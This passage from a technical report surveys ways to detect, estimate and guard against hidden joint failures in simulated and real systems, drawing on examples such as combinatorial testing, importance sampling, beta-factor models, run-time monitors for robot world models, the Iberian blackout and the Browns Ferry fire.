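*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes another related benchmark, AutumnBench, which has 43 small grid worlds. In one kind of test, a rule changes while the AI system is exploring a world, and the system has to detect the change. This tests whether the system recognises new behaviour, but not whether it learned a rule that rarely applied. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* tests how accurately a model learns interactions and whether it can handle long tasks and new combinations of objects. Testers could plant a coupling in worlds like these.

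An artificial world is much simpler than a power grid. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) presents artificial benchmarks for a different kind of model. It says a finding can be expected to carry over to a real task only if the task shares the mechanism behind the finding, and it warns against treating a good score as evidence that a model is safe to use. A model that found this planted coupling could still miss one that involves three conditions or builds up over a month.

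### Testing combinations of conditions

Engineers can also look for couplings by testing real components under many combinations of conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) studied how many conditions a software test needs to combine. It examined 329 error reports from a NASA data system, compared them with earlier studies, and counted the conditions that had to be true at once for each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

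In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have found 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault took four conditions to trigger. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of the failures, and none took more than six. Testing pairs was less effective for a NASA spacecraft's planning software, where it found over 80% of some types of bug but only about half of others.

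These findings mean that thorough testing takes far fewer tests. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations of settings. It has only 48,450,000 combinations of settings for any four inputs, and each test covers 4,845 of them because it sets every input. If no combination appeared twice, 10,000 tests would cover them all. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice.

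To apply this to a simulator, an engineer would list conditions such as extreme cold, low fuel stocks and high voltage, then generate tests that cover every combination of four conditions. The engineer would run each test both in the simulator and on the real components, connected as they would be in use. If the real components fail together and the simulated ones do not, the simulator may be missing a coupling. The tests alone do not give a value for U, because they include rare combinations far more often than those combinations occur in reality.

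The method works better for settings than for breakdowns, because a typical test would switch off many parts of a power grid at once, and the grid would collapse whatever the other conditions were. It can also miss failures that depend on continuous quantities, because testers divide these into ranges and try one value from each. If one range is 420 to 440 kV and they try 425, they will miss a relay that disconnects a plant at 435. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may be less effective when a failure depends on the order of events.

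*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, recommends testing all combinations of four to six conditions, but notes that even this does not guarantee finding every defect. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incidents, found that tests often miss defects that appear only when several events coincide.

Tang and colleagues found that in 11 of 55 cloud incidents at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each system worked as specified but the combination failed. In one, a monitoring program that was no longer registered reported that Google's user-identification system was using no resources. A second program treated zero as the expected load and cut the system's allowance, which disrupted YouTube and Gmail.

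They also collected 120 such failures from seven open-source systems. One involved Flink, which processes data, and YARN, which allocates computers to programs. Flink repeated its unmet requests every half second. YARN normally responded in time, but it took longer when Flink needed many computers at once. Flink then re-sent every outstanding request, until thousands of requests had overloaded YARN. This was a rare strong coupling, and its switching condition was a response time of more than half a second. Some of the 120 cases don't fit that description, because they were fixed mismatches that caused trouble every time someone used a certain type of file.

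Testing two of the systems together, Spark and Hive, revealed 15 new discrepancies in how they exchange data, and developers acknowledged nine of them. Such tests need working copies of both systems, which testers can get for software but rarely for national grids. They also cover only the conditions that someone has listed.

### Finding rare events with fewer runs

A simulator may contain a coupling that switches on so rarely that nobody sees it operate. The chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 event in n independent runs is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 runs. Estimating the event's probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 occurrences, or about a million runs.

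Importance sampling reduces this number by making the rare event more common and then weighting each run to correct for the change. A run with probability p in the original simulator and q in the altered one gets a weight of p/q.

Dong and colleagues used this correction to train AI agents on two other benchmarks, where they set the rate of risky cases at 10%. During training they raised it to 40% to give the agents enough risky examples. Each risky case had a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and each safe one a weight of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. In 1,000 training cases, the 400 risky ones count as 100 and the 600 safe ones as 900, which restores the original proportions. If half of the risky cases end in harm, the agents train on 200 harmful cases instead of 50, but the weighted rate of harm is still 5%.

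This method saves many more runs when the condition is rarer. Suppose a switching condition occurs in one run in 10,000 and causes a joint failure half the time. If an engineer makes the condition occur in half of all runs, 1,000 runs will contain about 250 joint failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated probability is 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005, which matches the true probability.

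This example is easy because the engineer already knows the condition. In other cases a program has to search for it, and may find only some of the ways a failure can happen. If it almost never samples the one that accounts for 99% of the probability, the estimate will usually be about 100 times too low. On the rare occasions when it does, that sample gets an enormous weight and the estimate jumps. Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They estimated how often language models produce particular rare outputs by altering the models to make those outputs more likely. For some events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But with 128 samples per estimate on a small model, errors of up to about a factor of 16 were within the normal range.

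Engineers have used such methods on vehicles for years. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues tried on aircraft, trains a program to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. It finds examples of failures but doesn't estimate their total probability. Feng, Sun and colleagues estimated the probability too, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated cars to drive normally most of the time but make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. This raised the crash rate of the self-driving car under test from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test. To correct for the increase, they weighted each crash, on average, as about one 20,000th of a crash. The weighted crash rate matched that from ordinary simulation, within the margin of error, and took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million.

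Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Ordinary sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a method that learns to generate varied failures did so in about 3%. These percentages measure how well each search worked, not how often the truck would crash. But the collisions found by adaptive stress testing were mostly alike, and they were less likely to happen in reality than those found by the learned method.

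Another approach, subset simulation, divides a rare event into more common steps. For example, if one run in ten comes fairly close to a collision, one in ten of those comes closer still, and the pattern continues, a 1-in-10,000 event takes four steps. The engineer needs enough runs to estimate each step, but not enough for the whole sequence to occur by chance. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of tests for self-driving systems, reports that companies already use similar techniques but find them difficult when a scenario has many variables. These techniques may also work poorly for a coupling that switches on abruptly, because there may be no near misses to guide the search.

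*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed error limit for a finite number of samples. Such a guarantee covers errors from sampling too few runs, not errors in the simulator. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cautions that failure searches and probability estimates do not guarantee safety in general, because they may not cover every scenario.

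None of these methods can find a coupling that the simulator lacks. Warner and colleagues varied only the truck's errors in locating the other vehicle, so they could not have found a crash that began with a brake failure. Ma and colleagues similarly point out that calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, cannot restore a hazard that the model does not represent.

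## Safety margins for couplings nobody has modelled

Engineers can allow for couplings they haven't identified. They can assume a higher probability of joint failure than the simulator gives, or build and run the system so that failures spread less easily. Either kind of margin wastes some resources, because it also guards against couplings that don't exist.

### Bounds that assume nothing

The most cautious calculation makes no assumption about how components depend on each other. If A fails with probability a and B with probability b, then

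max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b).

The upper limit holds because two components can't fail together more often than either one fails. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) traces such bounds to George Boole in 1854 and credits these limits to Maurice Fréchet in 1935. It recommends using bounds where analysts would otherwise assume independence without evidence, and warns that parts designed to work independently may stop doing so in abnormal conditions such as a fire.

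In the two-component example, each component fails with probability 0.0011, so the probability of joint failure lies between 0 and 0.0011, or 1,100 in a million. Assuming independence gives 1.2 in a million, but the true probability is 101 in a million. The upper limit is safe to use, but it is 11 times the true probability.

The upper limit also stays the same when equally reliable backups are added. With ten such components instead of two, the upper limit on all ten failing together is still 0.0011. Bringing it below one in a million would require a single component that fails less than once in a million days by itself, and the other nine would then be unnecessary. A company that acted only on the upper limit would never buy a backup, and would reject almost any plan that relied on one.

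The bounds are much more useful when a single failure is enough to cause harm. The probability that at least one of the two components fails is between 0.0011 and 0.0022, however the two failures depend on each other.

### The beta factor

The nuclear industry has long used a figure between these extremes. Its beta-factor model, which dates from 1974, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a shared cause that disables all the similar components at once. If two components each fail with probability q, then

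P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]².

With q = 0.0011 and β = 0.1, this gives about 111 in a million, close to the true 101, and nobody has to identify the switching condition. But the estimate is close only because the chosen β is near the true share of each component's failures that the switching condition accounts for, which is 9% in this example. A β of 0.01 would give 12 in a million, about an eighth of the true figure.

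*A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) found 20 versions of the β-factor model. The original works well for two components but underestimates the reliability of systems with more backups, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component when a real one may disable only some. Some later versions add separate factors for a third and fourth failure.

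Where records are scarce, experts can estimate β with a checklist. In Humphreys' method, they grade eight features from A (worst) to E (best), including the distance between components, their similarity and the training of staff. Each grade carries a number of points, and β is the total divided by 51,000. The points in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) give a β of 30% for eight As, 7.2% for eight Bs and 0.1% for eight Es. Two experts who differed by one grade on every feature would disagree about β by a factor of about four. Analysts of Britain's gas-cooled reactors normally use another checklist, the Unified Partial Method, according to Rowlands and El-Shanawany's *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*.

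Estimates of β from maintenance records may differ greatly from expert judgement. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values of β from 11% to 20% for equipment such as valves and gas detectors, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook, and concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. For shutdown valves, β rose from 5% to 12%, which would raise the probability of joint failure in the two-component example from 56 to 133 in a million. The installations also differed greatly, and some had no shared failures for certain equipment.

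American nuclear analysts mostly use a measure related to β called the alpha factor, which is the fraction of failure events that involve a given number of components. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) reports that the industry average for pairs was 4.7% in data from 1980 to 1995 but 1.7% in data from 1995 to 2005. These averages correspond to β values of about 9% and 3.4%. The paper adds that deciding which events had a shared cause takes engineering judgement, and that the analysis software kept using an average of 4.1% after the published tables had changed to 2.6%.

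The estimates get harder to make as plants get safer, because there are fewer failures to base them on. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American database has 164 shared-cause events for 1997–2001 but only 13 for 2017–2020. It also reports that the average alpha factors for failures with environmental causes, such as extreme temperatures or debris, were two to three times the general average. A single β for all conditions would therefore be too low for these failures.

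A β estimated before an improvement can also mislead afterwards. If engineers cut the everyday failure probability in the two-component example from 0.001 to 0.0001 but leave the switching condition in place, q falls to 0.0002. A β of 0.1 then gives a joint failure probability of 20 in a million, but the true value is still 100 in a million.

The biggest limitation for unknown couplings is that analysts still have to decide which components might fail together. They apply β within groups of similar components, such as a reactor's backup pumps, and would not normally put a gas well and a power line in one group. They also could not give every pair of components its own shared cause with a β of 0.1. In a system of 100 components, each component would have 99 such causes, which together would have to produce almost ten times as many failures as the component has.

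### Ranges instead of single numbers

If a joint failure has never happened, the choice of statistical method can matter more than the data. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) discusses a system of four redundant components with 36 recorded failure events. One component failed in 35 of them and two failed in the other. To estimate how often all four would fail, analysts combine these records with a starting estimate. Two standard choices of starting estimate gave answers of 0.1% and 2.5% of events.

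Imprecise probability replaces the single starting estimate with a range. The new estimate is

(n + st)/(N + s),

where n is the number of events in which all four components failed, N is the number of all events, t is the starting estimate and s is the weight it gets, measured in events. Troffaes and colleagues let t vary from 0 to 0.5% and s from 1 to 10. With n = 0 and N = 36, the answer lies between 0 and 0.11%. The largest s has a simple meaning: after ten single failures in a row, the upper limit would fall by half.

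The upper limit still depends on the 0.5% that somebody chose. If an unknown coupling made all four components fail in 5% of events, the true rate would fall outside the range, and 36 events would have a 16% chance of including no such failure.

Given a range, a planner can prepare for its worst end. Suppose a plan earns 1 more per day than the alternative but exposes the company to the joint failure in the two-component example. The table shows the expected daily loss from that failure and whether the planner would accept the plan.

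| Probability of joint failure | Failure costs 5,000 | Failure costs 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: 1.2 in a million | 0.006, accept | 0.06, accept |
| β from 5% to 12%: at worst 133 in a million | 0.66, accept | 6.6, reject |
| Fréchet limit: 1,100 in a million | 5.5, reject | 55, reject |
| Truth: 101 in a million | 0.5, accept | 5.1, reject |

Assuming independence leads to the wrong decision when the failure causes a very large loss, and using the Fréchet limit leads to the wrong decision when the loss is smaller. Using the range for β leads to the right decision in both cases, but only because the range happens to contain the true value.

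An interval Markov decision process applies the same idea to a sequence of decisions. It gives each possible next state a range of probabilities, and the planner calculates the value of a state s as

V(s) = max over actions of min over allowed probabilities of [reward + Σ p(s′)V(s′)].

The minimum is usually taken separately at each step, as if the least favourable probabilities held for every action. This can make long plans look worse than they would under any consistent set of probabilities. ARIA's interest in uncertainty that a single probability can't express leads towards models of this kind.

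The ranges have to cover the probability of the joint failure itself. Suppose an engineer gives each of the two components a failure probability between 0.0005 and 0.002 but still multiplies the two probabilities. The highest joint probability is then 4 in a million, 1/25 of the true value. A factored model with wide ranges on every factor can therefore look cautious and still treat the components as independent.

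### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a component guarantees as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Engineers can then combine components by checking that each assumption follows from another component's guarantee, without looking inside them. If the gas network's contract assumes that the wells have electricity, the guarantee no longer applies in a blackout, and the contract doesn't limit how badly the gas supply may fail.

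Two contracts can depend on each other, as those for the gas and electricity networks would. Engineers can avoid circular reasoning by arguing forward in time. If both guarantees held a minute ago, and each network needs only the other's supply from the last minute, both hold now. But if an outside event breaks either guarantee, this argument no longer supports either one.

Spain's voltage rules worked roughly like two contracts, one for the grid and one for the power stations. As written, the two were compatible but left little or no margin, and some relays had settings that violated them.

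A second, weaker contract can apply when the first lapses. A gas company might guarantee eight hours of reduced supply during a blackout, which would require backup generators at the wells. Suppliers have an incentive to assume a lot and promise little, so someone responsible for the whole system has to negotiate the terms. Like a proof, a contract can't cover an assumption nobody wrote down, but software can check the written assumptions while the system runs.

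### Watching for a wrong model

Run-time monitoring compares a model's predictions with what actually happens and switches to a safer action when they diverge. It can work even if nobody knows which coupling is missing, as long as the coupling produces a visible error early enough for the switch to help.

Cao and Bansal tested this on robots with learned world models in *When World Models Lie* (September 2026). Each model condenses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts the next state. A safety filter scores the predicted state by whether the robot could still avoid an accident from there. If the score is too low, the filter replaces the planned action with the one it rates safest. But the filter learns its scores from the world model's predictions, so it inherits the model's mistakes.

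Their filter measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one it infers from the next images. It uses recent distances to draw a region around the next prediction, then judges the action by the worst score in that region. In the simulated arm test below, the target was for the region to miss the true state on 20% of steps. After each miss, the filter lowered its tolerance for misses by 0.04, which enlarges the region, and after each hit it raised the tolerance by 0.01. The researchers used earlier runs to set a maximum size for the region.

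They compared it with three existing filters:

- A simulated car drove into a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The existing filters let it hit an obstacle, and the new one steered it away.
- A simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the model's ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest accidents. When the researchers gave the model delayed images or the wrong time step, it completed the most tasks, though one older filter had fewer accidents because it kept stopping the arm.
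- A real arm threw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. Over 480 runs, the researchers replayed recorded throws and counted how many failures each filter prevented. With delayed images, the best of the older filters prevented half as many as the new one.

One of the older filters runs several models and becomes cautious when their predictions disagree. In the slippery zone, the predictions agreed but were all wrong. Models trained on the same recordings are likely to lack the same coupling, so their agreement is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

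Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the true state falls outside the region. With the simulated arm's settings, there is at least a 95% chance that the state falls outside on no more than 30% of steps in a long run, provided new runs resemble the earlier ones. A coupling that operates on one step in 1,000 could push the state outside the region every time without exceeding that limit. They acknowledge that the method only reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

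### Does the warning come in time?

A monitor has to detect the error, choose a response and carry it out before the next component fails. The slippery zone made the car's predictions wrong some time before the car reached the obstacle, but a relay with a faulty setting may cause no error until it disconnects a power station.

The real robot arm ran at 15 steps a second, and the filter's calculation took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the older filters took. In the simulated power network described earlier, the first plant disconnected after 0.16 seconds. A monitor running at the robot's speed would have had only two readings by then, and the voltage controls would still have needed time to act. In Spain, 27 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the collapse, which might be long enough for automatic equipment but not for manual switching.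 The gilt crisis lasted days, long enough for the Bank of England to step in.

More sensitive monitors give earlier warnings but more false alarms. A monitor that runs 15 checks a second and gives a false alarm on one check in 1,000 would produce about one false alarm a minute. Even a monitor with one false alarm a year would produce 27 for each joint failure in the two-component example, and staff might learn to ignore it.

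### When the safe action is the coupling

A fallback that is safe for one component can be dangerous when many use it at once. Stopping is usually safe for one car, but Waymo's cars blocked streets when many stopped during the same blackout. In 2007 and 2022, funds that sold assets to reduce their own risk made losses worse for others.

Testing one vehicle will not reveal whether a whole fleet can stop at once. Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles stops for six minutes once every 1,000 hours. If the stops are independent, an average of 0.1 vehicles are stopped at any moment. If one shared condition triggers all the stops, the average is still 0.1 and each vehicle's record is the same, but the whole fleet stops at once about every six weeks.

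Developers can give vehicles a fallback that doesn't need shared staff or road space, such as pulling into a side street. They can also vary the thresholds at which vehicles stop so that fewer stop together, though this leaves some running longer in conditions that may be unsafe. Varied thresholds work badly when each withdrawal makes conditions worse for the rest, as each disconnection did in Spain.

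### Separation, buffers and circuit breakers

Physical separation can remove a coupling that nobody has identified. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged more than 1,600 cables. Some served several backup cooling systems that had seemed independent but whose cables ran through the same space. American regulators later required fire barriers or distance between the cables of redundant systems. Either measure also protects against fires that start in ways nobody has thought of.

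Separating systems costs money and gives up the help they could provide each other if connected. The linked sandpile networks, for example, absorbed each other's extra load. The Texas grid is largely separate from its neighbours, and its links to them can carry only about 1,200 MW. These links could cover only a small part of the shortfall in February 2021, when power cuts reached 20,000 MW, although the neighbouring grids were also short of power and might not have had much more to send.

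Buffers leave the coupling in place but let a component withstand more before it fails. They can work even if the calculation behind them is wrong, as PJM's extra reserve did in 2018–19, though its customers paid for it. A buffer can also hide a coupling until the buffer runs out, as a substation's batteries do in short power cuts, so operators need to monitor how much is left. Refilling a buffer can strain something else, as it did in the Bank of England's exercise, where LDI funds put pressure on the corporate bond market.

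Circuit breakers cut a link when too much passes through it. This helps if the disconnected part was spreading damage, but does harm if it was supporting the rest. Both happened in the Iberian blackout. After the lines to France disconnected, almost all of the rest of continental Europe kept its power. But relays protecting the equipment at wind and solar plants also disconnected plants that had been holding the voltage down.

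Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to interrupt panic selling. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. Falls in the index closed the market on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator then suspended the scheme. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the two limits were so close together that investors who saw the first pause had reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, in case the market closed before they could.
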